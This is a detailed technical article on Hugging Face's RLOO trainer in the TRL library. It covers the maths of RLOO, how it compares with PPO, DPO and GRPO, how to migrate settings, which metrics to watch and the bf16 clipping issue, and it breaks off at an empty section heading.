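# Hugging Face's "Putting RL back in RLHF": the RLOO trainer in TRL

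## What the 2024 post proposed and where it fits at Hugging Face

*Putting RL back in RLHF*, a blog post Hugging Face published on 12 June 2024, introduced the RLOO trainer, a tool for training language models by reinforcement learning. Hugging Face hosts AI models and develops open-source software for them. The trainer is part of TRL, the company's library for post-training, which is the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) is a method for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to score well on a reward learned from human preferences. Hugging Face offered RLOO as a less computationally demanding alternative to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in early RLHF.

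Shengyi Costa Huang, one of TRL's developers, and Arash Ahmadian, a researcher at the AI company Cohere, wrote the post. The credits under its Chinese translation, *将强化学习重新引入 RLHF*, list both names. Ahmadian was the first author of the paper that proposed RLOO for language models.

"Putting RL back in RLHF" made three main claims about RLOO. It used roughly 50 to 70% less GPU memory than PPO, depending on model size. It ran twice as fast as PPO with 1-billion-parameter models and up to three times as fast with 6.9-billion-parameter models. It was also competitive with PPO in win rate and consistently beat offline methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, here OpenAI's GPT-4, prefers the model's output to a reference text.

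### The RLHF pipeline and its models

The trainer is based on *Back to Basics*, a Cohere paper by Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024). They trace the standard RLHF pipeline to Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI and divide it into three stages.

In the first stage, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on prompts paired with good answers, typically written by people. This produces the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model.

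In the second, people look at pairs of completions (a completion is the text a model generates in response to a prompt) and mark the better one. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which gives a completion y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y). The loss on each pair is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the preferred completion, y⁻ the other one, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the reward model scores both completions equally, the loss is 0.69. If it puts the preferred one two points ahead, the loss falls to 0.13. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so a score of 3 means little until one knows what other completions of the same prompt receive.

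The third stage is the reinforcement learning. The policy, which is the language model in training, generates completions; the reward model scores them; and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring completions become more probable. A policy that maximises the score and nothing else loses coherence. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and deduct a KL penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from it:

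R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy assigns to the completion, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model assigns to it. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own completions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient β controls how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference model. With β at 0.05, a completion that is about 55 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.2 points.

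PPO keeps four models in memory during this stage: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The value model learns alongside the policy and predicts, at each token (a word or piece of a word), how much reward is still to come. PPO needs these predictions because it treats every token as a separate action, but the reward model scores only the finished completion. PPO compares the predictions with what follows to estimate which tokens did better than expected. It also limits its updates by clipping. It divides an output's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that generated it, and pushing that ratio outside a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, does not improve the training objective further.

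RLOO keeps the policy, the reference model and the reward model but drops the value model. It treats the whole completion as one action. For each prompt, it samples several completions and estimates the expected reward for each one as the average reward of the others.

### Why reinforcement learning had to come "back"

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes more than the value model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any given reward function, the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty has a known form: its probability for a completion is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ). Solving that equation for the reward gives β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. If one puts this expression into the reward model's loss, the prompt term cancels, because both completions in a pair answer the same prompt. What remains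 is a loss on the policy itself:

−log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

Minimising the DPO loss is ordinary supervised training on a dataset of preference pairs. The developer doesn't train a reward or value model, and the policy doesn't generate anything during training. DPO in this form is an offline method because it learns from a fixed dataset. PPO and RLOO are online methods because they train on completions sampled from the current model.

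Many people adopted DPO for its convenience. Hugging Face added a DPO trainer to TRL in version 0.5.0 (NewReleases, *v0.5.0 DPOTrainer and multiple bug fixes on PPOTrainer and SFTTrainer*), and Meta used DPO to post-train Llama 3. Nathan Lambert noted in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that by June 2024 TRL's DPO trainer had seven loss functions. Lambert, who had helped build the library, also reported that prominent friends of his considered the open-source tools for large-scale RLHF "largely broken". Wolfe writes in *REINFORCE* that people avoid online reinforcement learning because of its cost and complexity.

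Hugging Face's blog posts followed the same course. The TRL documentation lists two guides to RLHF from March and April 2023, a guide to DPO from that August, and then one on fine-tuning an image generator. The next post about reinforcement learning for language models is the RLOO post, published fourteen months after the April 2023 guide.

Some people doubted that anything of value had been lost. *RLHF without RL*, Panchenko's May 2024 contribution to the ICLR machine-learning conference, described a debate, sharpened by DPO, over whether RLHF was reinforcement learning at all. In ordinary online reinforcement learning, an agent learns something new from how an outside environment responds to its actions, but in RLHF the environment is the model itself. The only new information comes from human preferences, which go into the reward model before the third stage begins, so Panchenko thought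 the process was closer to offline or supervised learning.

That is a fair description of where the human information comes from, but sampling may still be useful because a reward model can score text that no annotator ever saw, including mistakes a policy starts to make only after some training. Plain DPO cannot react to those mistakes because its pairs are fixed in advance. Whether reacting to them justifies the extra resources is an empirical question, and Hugging Face cited two studies, from February and May 2024, as part of a growing body of evidence that online training outperforms offline methods such as DPO.

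### Where the method came from

The leave-one-out idea is older than both the post and its use in RLHF. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, dates from a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. It raises the log-probability of an output in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward. Ahmadian and colleagues credit Kool and colleagues (2019) with the version that computes each sample's baseline from the other samples. Their own contribution was to apply it to RLHF and to argue that PPO was the wrong method for RLHF. They released the first version of their paper in February 2024, and it appeared at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, that August.

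PPO comes from a tradition of training policies from random weights, where gradient estimates are noisy and one oversized update can ruin a run. Its value model and clipping are meant to keep such training stable. An SFT model is already competent and concentrates most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so Ahmadian and colleagues expected much less noise and much less need for these safeguards.

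Ahmadian and colleagues checked this by weakening PPO's safeguards one at a time and watching the reward during training. PPO's λ setting controls how much it relies on the value model's predictions instead of the actual rewards. Relying on predictions reduces noise but introduces bias wherever they are wrong. They tried λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward was highest at 1, where the estimate uses the full reward that follows each token, and fell with each lower value. Turning off clipping made no meaningful difference to learning, and with clipping on, the loss was clipped less than 5% of the time.

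At λ = 1, PPO still subtracts the value model's prediction as a baseline. The result of these runs is therefore evidence against mixing predictions into the reward, but it does not show whether a baseline that needs less compute would work as well. Answering that requires comparing RLOO with PPO. Ahmadian put the general message more bluntly in an interview on the podcast TalkRL, saying that fine-tuning a language model with reinforcement learning is not a difficult optimisation problem and that methods the rest of the field regards as obsolete work well for it.

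In a footnote to the ACL version, Ahmadian and colleagues describe the open-source implementation in TRL as a collaboration with the Hugging Face team. The post by Costa Huang and Ahmadian credits Ahmadian with the fast, vectorised code that computes the advantages (how far each completion's reward is above or below its baseline), and Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* documentation credits Huang with contributing the method to the library.

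### Hugging Face's online trainers, 2024 to 2026

Huang had worked on PPO before RLOO. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code, written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, in current frameworks and recorded the small choices that accounts of RLHF often leave out. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) followed in March with an open reproduction of OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. Much of the June release came from this second project. Hugging Face based a new PPO trainer, PPOv2, on the project's code and then built the RLOO trainer on PPOv2. The experiments in the post started from the project's SFT and reward models.

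TRL 0.9.3 introduced both the RLOO and PPOv2 trainers. The release notes, reproduced on NewReleases as *v0.9.3 RLOO / PPOv2 Trainer, RM Visualization*, label PPOv2 experimental and describe it as closer to OpenAI's implementation than TRL's existing PPO trainer. In a later release, Hugging Face removed the old PPO trainer and gave its name to PPOv2, according to NewReleases' *Major and breaking changes*.

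TRL soon added other online methods. Version 0.10.1 brought online DPO, a Google DeepMind method that keeps the DPO loss but drops the fixed dataset. According to the notes on NewReleases, the policy generates two completions for each prompt, a reward model picks the better one, and the pair is immediately used for training. Huang was one of the four contributors. Version 0.11.0, also recorded on NewReleases, added Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), from researchers at Microsoft, MIT and Wisconsin. Within a few releases of the post, users could choose among several online algorithms in TRL, some of which kept the DPO loss that RLOO was meant to compete with.

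The larger change came in 2025 from mathematics and code. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is closely related to RLOO. It also works without a value model, and it compares each completion with the mean of its whole group. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation traces it to DeepSeekMath, a paper from the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek, which then used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. On 28 January 2025 Hugging Face announced Open-R1, a fully open reproduction of R1, and its *Paper Index* offers a GRPO configuration based on an Open-R1 recipe. Reinforcement learning had returned to Hugging Face's library, but increasingly without human feedback, because the reward in this kind of training often comes from a program that checks the answer rather than from a model trained on human preferences.

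Shirin Yamani refactored the RLOO trainer, and by October 2025 Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* credited her alongside Huang. The introductory example in that edition used general chat prompts with a dummy reward. The example in the 2026 edition trains a small Qwen model on math problems and rewards it for correct answers.

TRL reached version 1.0 at the end of March 2026. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) divides the library's more than 75 methods into a stable part, where the company promises not to break users' code without a new major version, and an experimental part with no such promise. RLOO is in the stable part, together with GRPO, DPO, supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling. GRPO and RLOO are the only stable online trainers on the mid-2026 list in the Hugging Face documentation. The list marks PPO, whose code the RLOO trainer was developed from, as experimental, along with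 online DPO, XPO and Nash-MD (another online preference method).

### How much use RLOO gets

RLOO's stable status in TRL is weak evidence that it is popular. Hugging Face decides whether to promote a trainer by weighing how much people use the method against the work of maintaining it, so a trainer can become stable without wide use if it is easy to maintain. RLOO is very easy to maintain because large parts of its code duplicate the GRPO trainer almost line for line. Hugging Face reports three million TRL downloads a month, but that figure covers the whole library, and most deployments are private.

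In the Python Package Index description of TRL 1.19.0, the newest release, Hugging Face features GRPO, DPO and several other trainers and announces that an asynchronous version of GRPO is now stable. It does not mention RLOO, which suggests modest use. Hugging Face still maintains the trainer, though. Its latest documentation includes an example script that applies RLOO to mathematical reasoning, and an earlier 2026 edition also had one for problems that combine images and text.

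Of the eight other training libraries that Hugging Face compared with TRL in March 2026, two, OpenRLHF and veRL, offered RLOO, and five offered GRPO or something close to it. The publisher Manning, in its summary of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, lists RLOO among the "widely used algorithms" alongside REINFORCE and PPO. These sources show that developers know the method and can run it without writing it themselves, but not how many models they have trained with it. The clearest examples from Hugging Face remain the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter checkpoints that accompanied the post.

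## How an RLOO update is computed

An RLOO update starts with a batch of prompts. For each prompt x, the policy independently samples k completions, y₁ to y_k. Ahmadian and colleagues used k = 2 and k = 4, and TRL's current default is 2.

### From completions to rewards

A language model generates text one token at a time, so the probability of a completion is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Its log-probability is therefore a sum:

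log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the t-th token and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. The trainer computes this sum under the policy and again under the reference model. The difference between the two sums is the logarithm in the KL penalty, so the reward of completion i is

R_i = r(x, y_i) − β [ log π(y_i|x) − log π_ref(y_i|x) ]

For a single completion, the difference in brackets is only a rough estimate of the KL divergence. The true divergence is never negative, but the difference is negative when the policy assigns the completion a lower probability than the reference model does, and the penalty then becomes a small bonus.

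The worked example in the 2024 post contains a mistake. Three tokens have log-probabilities of −12.3, −8.3 and −2.3 under the policy and −11.3, −8.4 and −2.0 under the reference model. The differences add up to −1.2, and the reward model's score is 1.0. The post's code adds these two numbers and gets a reward of −0.2. It should subtract β times the sum of the differences from the score. With β = 0.03, the value in Hugging Face's own experiments, the reward is 1 − 0.03 × (−1.2) = 1.036. A policy trained on the printed formula would get a higher reward by moving away from the reference model, which the penalty is supposed to prevent.

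The trainer itself probably never contained the mistake. In the TRL 0.9.4 documentation, from the same period, Hugging Face correctly defines the reward as the score minus β times the summed difference.

### Why the whole completion is one action

PPO would divide the reward of 1.036 among the three tokens. The first would get 0.030 and the second −0.003, both from the KL penalty alone, and the last would get 1.009, because the reward model's score is added to the final token's reward. RLOO treats the whole completion as a single action and assigns it the full 1.036.

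Ahmadian and colleagues justify this by how text generation works. In reinforcement learning, the environment usually responds to each action, often unpredictably. When a language model generates text, picking a token just adds it to the text, and only the finished text receives a reward. They conclude that the task reduces to a bandit problem, a decision with a single step, in which the prompt is the situation, the completion is the action, and one reward follows.

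Because of this simplification, every token in a completion gets the same advantage. If a good summary contains one false sentence, RLOO makes that sentence more likely along with the rest. Distinguishing the error's effect on the reward from that of the rest of the summary takes many samples, some with the error and some without. In *Lecture 4* of his RLHF course, Lambert lists credit for individual tokens among the reasons a developer might choose PPO even though it needs more computing resources.

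### The baseline and the advantage

The baseline for each completion is the mean reward of the other k − 1 completions, and the advantage is the difference between the completion's own reward and that baseline:

b_i = (1/(k−1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j

A_i = R_i − b_i

In the post's example, four completions of one prompt have rewards of 1, 2, 5 and 8.

| Reward | Mean of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
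| 1 | 5.00 | −4.00 |
| 2 | 4.67 | −2.67 |
| 5 | 3.67 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 2.67 | 5.33 |

The code computes all four baselines at once by subtracting each reward from the total, 16, and dividing by 3. The advantages always add up to zero, so RLOO makes some completions of a prompt more likely and others less likely.

The example has two more prompts, with rewards of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 3, 4, 7, 10. Their advantages are the same as the first prompt's because adding a constant to every reward shifts the baseline by the same amount. This suits reward models, whose scores are meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

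The moving average of all rewards seen during training is a baseline that takes less compute, because it needs only one completion per prompt. But if one prompt tends to get high scores, even its poor completions can land above the average. The leave-one-out baseline, which Ahmadian and colleagues compare to a value model without parameters, adapts to the prompt but takes more time for sampling. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, used this baseline to train a model that plans short routes through a set of cities. They already wanted several samples per problem for efficiency, so the baseline required no extra samples.

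### Why the estimate is unbiased

The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, Σ_y π(y|x) R(x, y), where the sum runs over every possible completion. Nobody can compute that sum, but its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters can be rewritten as an average over samples. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient is

E[ R(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) ]

with y drawn from the policy. This is the REINFORCE formula. Lecture notes from Stanford derive it for cases where one can evaluate the reward but cannot differentiate it. A program that checks answers will therefore do as well as a neural reward model.

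Subtracting a baseline b from the reward removes the term E[ b ∇log π(y|x) ]. If b does not depend on y, this term is

b Σ_y π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = b ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0

because probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The leave-one-out baseline meets the condition: the policy samples the other completions independently, so their rewards carry no information about which y_i it drew. The baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average.

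The reward R contains log π(y|x), which changes with the parameters, so differentiating the expected reward adds the term −β E[ ∇log π(y|x) ]. This term is zero by the same identity, so TRL can treat R as a fixed number and compute the KL penalty without tracking gradients through it.

If the baseline were the mean of the whole group, it would include the completion's own reward, R_i, with weight 1/k. Subtracting it would remove 1/k of the true gradient on average, so the expected estimate would be (k−1)/k times the true gradient. This bias is harmless because it shrinks the expected gradient without changing its direction.

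For example, suppose a policy has one parameter, θ, and answers a question correctly with probability σ(θ) = 0.5. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The true gradient of the expected reward is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With k = 2, half of all pairs contain two equal rewards and contribute nothing. In the other half, the RLOO advantages are 1 and −1, and the gradient estimate is 0.5. The average over all pairs is therefore 0.25, which matches the true gradient. With the group mean as the baseline, the advantages shrink to 0.5 and −0.5, and the average estimate falls to 0.125.

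### The loss and its PPO form

The last step is to weight each completion's log-probability by its advantage:

L = −(1/k) Σ_i A_i log π(y_i|x)

The minus sign is there because optimisers minimise. Lowering L raises the probability of completions with positive advantages and lowers that of the others.

The post's teaching code omits the minus sign from the loss. It subtracts a made-up baseline of 0.9 from the reward of −0.2 and multiplies the result, −1.1, by the completion's log-probability of −22.9. The output, 25.19, is labelled "reinforce_loss", but minimising it would make a below-baseline completion more probable. Correcting both the sign and the baseline gives an advantage of 0.136 and a loss of 3.11. By coincidence, both versions push this completion's probability up, though the printed code pushes about eight times as hard.

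The trainer does not minimise L in this form. Hugging Face built it on the PPO trainer and kept PPO's loss, applied to whole completions:

L_PPO = −(1/k) Σ_i min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_i )

where ρ_i = π(y_i|x) / π_old(y_i|x) is the probability ratio, π_old is the policy that generated the completions, and ε is 0.2 by default. There is no logarithm in this formula, so it looks like a different method. But before the first update π and π_old are the same model, every ratio is 1, and clipping has no effect. The gradient of the ratio is ∇π/π_old = ρ ∇log π, which at ρ = 1 is just ∇log π. The two losses therefore have the same gradient.

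The post demonstrates this with a model that chooses among four tokens. Its raw outputs (logits) are 1, 2, 1 and 1, it picks the second token, and the advantage is 1. The second token has a probability of about 0.475 and each of the others about 0.175. The gradient of the ratio is 0.5246 for the second logit and −0.1749 for each of the others, and the gradient of the log-probability is the same.

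Hugging Face cites *A2C is a special case of PPO* (Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2022) for this equivalence. Huang, the paper's lead author, is also one of the post's two authors. The paper proves the equivalence for A2C, which uses the same log-probability loss as REINFORCE but with a learned value model. Huang and colleagues also trained A2C and PPO on a simple pole-balancing task with matched settings and random seeds, and the models were identical after 3,000 steps.

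Two losses can have the same gradient but different values. The advantages of a prompt's completions add up to zero, so when every ratio is 1, the PPO form of the loss is zero even though its gradient is not. The logged loss is therefore a poor indicator of whether the policy is learning.

The equivalence with REINFORCE holds only for the first update on each batch of completions. The 2024 documentation describes RLOO in TRL as PPO with one epoch and one mini-batch, but its commands for the released models set both to 2, which gives four updates per batch. After the first update, the policy has changed and clipping can take effect. Rounding errors can also shift the ratio away from 1 before any update.

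### How GRPO differs

GRPO compares each completion with the mean of its whole group, including the completion itself. For the rewards 1, 2, 5 and 8 the group mean is 4, and the differences from it are −3, −2, 1 and 4. Multiplying them by 4/3 gives the RLOO advantages. This holds for any rewards. If S is the sum of the group's rewards, then

A_i = R_i − (S − R_i)/(k−1) = (k/(k−1)) (R_i − S/k)

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, and *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) both contain this derivation. The second adds that a constant factor makes no difference to training because adjusting the learning rate can compensate for it. The factor is 2 for two completions and 1.07 for sixteen. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, someone switching from GRPO to RLOO should expect a result that is "slightly cleaner, not different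 in kind".

GRPO's other departures from RLOO matter more. It usually divides the differences by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (R_i − mean) / std

In the example the standard deviation is 2.74, so the advantages become −1.10, −0.73, 0.37 and 1.46. The divisor varies from prompt to prompt, so changing the learning rate cannot compensate for it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call the result a difficulty bias. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy generates eight answers per question. If four are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the advantages. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it triples them. The division therefore gives very hard and very easy questions more weight in the update.

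The division also changes the objective. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites an earlier result that, for large groups with right-or-wrong rewards and ignoring clipping, GRPO is equivalent to RLOO with 2 arcsin √p as the reward, where p is the probability of a correct answer. GRPO therefore gives an improvement from 90% to 100% about three times as much weight as one from 50% to 60%, while RLOO weights them equally.

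With reward-model scores, the division discards the size of the gaps between completions. When k is 2, any two unequal scores give advantages of 1 and −1, whether they are 0.1 or 10 points apart. A difference of 0.1 may be noise in the reward model, and RLOO would give it little weight.

GRPO's original loss also divides each completion's summed token loss by the completion's length. Liu and colleagues point out that a long wrong answer then receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so the policy drifts towards long wrong answers. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions. Its advantages are the RLOO advantages times (k−1)/k. In TRL, it is a loss option of the GRPO trainer.

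RLOO and GRPO also apply the KL penalty in different places. RLOO includes it in the reward before subtracting the baseline, so its effect on the advantage depends on how far a completion has drifted compared with the others for the same prompt. GRPO computes advantages from the raw scores and adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term with its own gradient, so dividing by the standard deviation doesn't rescale the penalty for each prompt. Many GRPO recipes now set β to 0. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, whereas a rule that checks answers isn't limited to a particular kind of text. TRL's RLOO trainer still has a default β of 0.05, which is sensible when the reward comes from a learned model.

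### The case against PPO's extra machinery

The formula behind PPO's λ setting helps to explain why Ahmadian and colleagues got the highest reward at λ = 1. PPO computes the advantage of token t by generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at token t, and V(s_t) is the value model's prediction from the prompt and the tokens before t. The full formula includes a discount factor, which is 1 in these experiments. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving only the baseline V(s_t).

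At lower values of λ, the predictions partly replace the reward. Lambert gives 0.95 as the typical value. With that setting, the reward model's score has a weight of only 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.6%, in the first token's advantage in a 100-token completion. The rest depends almost entirely on the value model's predictions. This makes the estimates less noisy, but the λ experiments suggest that noise was not the main obstacle. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) repeats the argument that fine-tuning a language model is not noisy enough to justify PPO's safeguards, but it describes both PPO and REINFORCE because both remain in use.

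In their clipping experiments, Ahmadian and colleagues removed clipping from the policy and value-model losses, then also removed the probability ratio. Reward did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly.

These runs were preliminary, and the curves show the reward model's score, which can rise without the text getting better. The policy also changed slowly between batches, so the curves are weak evidence about runs that make many updates on the same completions, where the ratio can drift further from 1. TRL's RLOO trainer keeps clipping for such runs.

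## Setting up and debugging a run in TRL

Hugging Face published the commands for its two RLOO runs in the trainer's 2024 documentation. The task was TL;DR summarisation, in which the policy receives a Reddit post followed by "TL;DR:" and writes a short summary.

### The 2024 recipe

The policies were the 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open language models. Both runs started from the SFT and reward models of Huang's earlier summarisation project. They used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a β of 0.03 and one million episodes (sampled completions), with two completions per prompt.

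The 1B run processed 16 completions at a time on each GPU and accumulated gradients over 16 such batches before each update. The 6.9B run processed one completion at a time and accumulated gradients over 256. Both runs used 256 completions per GPU for each update, but the larger model needed more passes to get there.

If a completion did not end with the end-of-text token, the trainer replaced the reward model's score with a fixed penalty. This discourages the policy from writing until the length limit cuts it off. The penalty has to be low relative to the reward model's usual scores. A penalty of −1 would be clearly worse than the 3.9 and 6.8 that two finished summaries score in Hugging Face's sample log, but it would be a bonus with a reward model whose typical scores are around −5. If both completions of a prompt reach the length limit, they get the same fixed penalty, and only the KL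 penalty distinguishes them.

With two epochs and two mini-batches, the trainer updates the policy four times on each batch of completions. Only the first update uses completions from the current policy, and by the fourth they are three updates out of date.

### What a user writes now

In 2024 a user had to load the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the tokenizer, and tokenize the prompts. Since the rewrite in version 0.22.0, the trainer needs only a model, a dataset with a column of prompts and at least one reward function. It creates the reference model itself, or skips it if β is 0.

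A reward function is a Python function that returns one number per completion. The trainer also accepts the name of a reward model, or a list that mixes functions and models, in which case it adds up their rewards. A function can return `None` for prompts it doesn't apply to, so one run can combine a math checker with a code checker.

A version of the TL;DR run in the current interface might look like this, with `sft_model`, `reward_model` and `eos_id` standing for the user's own values:

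```python
from datasets import load_dataset
from trl import RLOOConfig, RLOOTrainer

def unfinished(completion_ids, **kwargs):
    return [0.0 if eos_id in ids else -10.0 for ids in completion_ids]

trainer = RLOOTrainer(
    model=sft_model,
    reward_funcs=[reward_model, unfinished],
    args=RLOOConfig(learning_rate=3e-6, beta=0.03),
    train_dataset=load_dataset("trl-lib/tldr", split="train"),
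)
trainer.train()
```

The function `unfinished` approximates the old end-of-text penalty, which is no longer a setting. The trainer adds the function's −10 to the reward model's score, whereas the old penalty replaced that score.

Hugging Face's October 2025 documentation included a migration guide. The old setting names were deprecated but still worked then. They are gone from the 2026 edition, so a script from 2024 now needs rewriting. The table converts the main settings of the 1B run, assuming eight GPUs.

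| 2024 setting | Value | Current setting | Equivalent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rloo_k` | 2 | `num_generations` | 2 |
| `kl_coef` | 0.03 | `beta` | 0.03 |
| `cliprange` | 0.2 | `epsilon` | 0.2 |
| `num_ppo_epochs` | 2 | `num_iterations` | 2 |
| `num_mini_batches` | 2 | `steps_per_generation` | 32 |
| `total_episodes` | 1,000,000 | `max_steps` | about 980 |

The last two rows differ from the guide because `steps_per_generation` counts batches before gradient accumulation, whereas the guide presents it as a new name for `num_mini_batches`. With 16 accumulated batches per update, two updates per round of generation require a value of 32.

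The guide sets `max_steps` to the number of episodes divided by the number of accumulated batches, which is 62,500. This formula omits the batch size and the number of GPUs. On eight GPUs, each update uses 16 × 16 × 8 = 2,048 completions, so training on a million completions twice takes about 980 updates, and the guide's formula would make the run 64 times as long.

Generation is often the slowest part of online training. Setting `use_vllm=True` makes the trainer generate with vLLM, a program built for fast text generation. By default, vLLM now shares the training GPUs, but it can also run as a server on separate GPUs. Hugging Face's example for a 72-billion-parameter model uses four eight-GPU machines for training and a fifth for generation.

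### Which metrics to watch

In 2024 the main metric was `objective/rlhf_reward`, the reward after the KL penalty, which should keep rising. The current `reward` metric is the sum of the reward functions' outputs, without the KL penalty, so it has to be read together with `kl`. At a β of 0.03, a KL divergence of 50 subtracts 1.5 points. If the reward has risen by only one point by then, the objective has fallen. A fast rise in both metrics can also mean that the policy is producing text the reward model overrates. Reading samples is the most direct check, and `log_completions` prints them during training.

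`frac_reward_zero_std` is the share of samples whose prompt got the same reward for every completion. RLOO learns nothing from the reward on these prompts. A high value is normal when the reward is binary and each prompt has few completions. If the policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time, two completions get the same reward in 82% of cases, and eight completions all get the same reward in 43%. To lower the value, the user can sample more completions per prompt or choose prompts that the policy answers correctly only some of the time. Scores from a reward model rarely tie, so a high value with a reward model suggests identical completions or a fixed penalty that applies to all of them.

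`clip_ratio/region_mean` is the share of completions whose probability ratio the trainer clips. With one update per batch, the default, the ratio should be 1 and this share should be zero. With several updates per batch, some clipping is expected, and a rising share means the policy is moving far between rounds of generation. In the 2024 trainer, the corresponding warning sign was `val/ratio`, which Hugging Face advised users to investigate if it moved from around 1 to values such as 2 or 0.1.

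`completions/clipped_ratio` is the share of completions that hit the length limit. Despite its name, it is unrelated to PPO's clipping. If the ratio is high, either the limit is too low or the policy isn't learning to stop.

### The bf16 fault

The post warns of a clipping problem that appears even before the policy has changed. The problem comes from bf16, the 16-bit number format most developers use to train language models. It has 7 fraction bits, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008.

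The trainer computed each token's log-probability twice, once during generation and once at the start of training. The two computations are mathematically identical, but their rounding errors differ because the model generates tokens one by one and processes them in parallel during training. Hugging Face printed both sets of log-probabilities for two short completions. In fp32, a 32-bit format, the ratios of the two probabilities differed from 1 by about a thousandth of a percent. In bf16, they ranged from 0.89 to 1.09, with a standard deviation of 0.051.

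All of these ratios are between 0.8 and 1.2, so PPO, which clips each token separately, would clip none of them. RLOO uses the ratio for the whole completion, which is the product of the token ratios, so the errors in the log-probabilities add up. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the length, and for 50 tokens it is about 0.051 × √50 = 0.36. The clipping limits correspond to log-ratios of −0.22 and 0.18, so more than half of completions of this length would fall outside them.

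Not all of those completions lose their gradient. PPO's loss takes the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ)A, where ρ is the ratio and A the advantage, and this removes the gradient only on one side:

- If A is positive, the gradient disappears when ρ is above 1.2.
- If A is negative, it disappears when ρ is below 0.8.

In the other two cases, the gradient remains and is multiplied by ρ. Hugging Face's explanation is therefore too broad, since it has every completion with a ratio outside the range losing its gradient. If the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to the advantage, about 29% of 50-token completions would lose their gradient.

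That rough estimate agrees with Hugging Face's measurements. Clipping removed the gradient from about 3% of the batch data in PPO and 20 to 40% in RLOO. The share hardly changed when the developers made more updates on each batch. If real changes in the policy had caused the clipping, more updates should have increased it, so this is good evidence for a numerical cause.

### The ratio of 12.19

The post's whole-completion ratio of 12.1875 for its second example is wrong because the code sums ten log-probabilities from generation and only nine from training. The post gives a ratio of 1.0625 for the first example and concludes that the second completion loses its gradient.

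For the second completion, the ten generation values add up to −24.63 and the nine training values to −22.07. The difference of 2.56 comes almost entirely from the tenth token, which has a log-probability of −2.58 and no counterpart in the training pass. Without that token, the generation sum is −22.05 and the ratio is e^(−0.02), or about 0.98. The first completion is unaffected because its tenth token has a log-probability of zero.

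Even a real ratio of 12.19 would remove the gradient only if the advantage were positive. If the advantage were negative, the completion would get an update about twelve times too large. The measured loss of 20 to 40% does not depend on this example.

The printed values also suggest a second source of error: rounding each sum to bf16 before subtracting. The exact sums would give a ratio of 12.9 instead of 12.19. The rounded sums, −24.625 and −22.125, differ by 2.5 and give a ratio of 12.18, which bf16 rounds to exactly 12.1875. The first ratio fits the same calculation.

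If the trainer also kept its sums in bf16, rounding errors would be larger for longer completions, because the gap between adjacent bf16 values grows with the size of the number. Between 32 and 64, the gap is 0.25. Sums of −40.12 and −40.13 would round to −40.00 and −40.25, and a difference of one step gives a ratio of 1.28 or 0.78, both outside the clipping range. Summing in fp32 would fix this but leave the errors in the individual tokens.

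### Mismatch between engines

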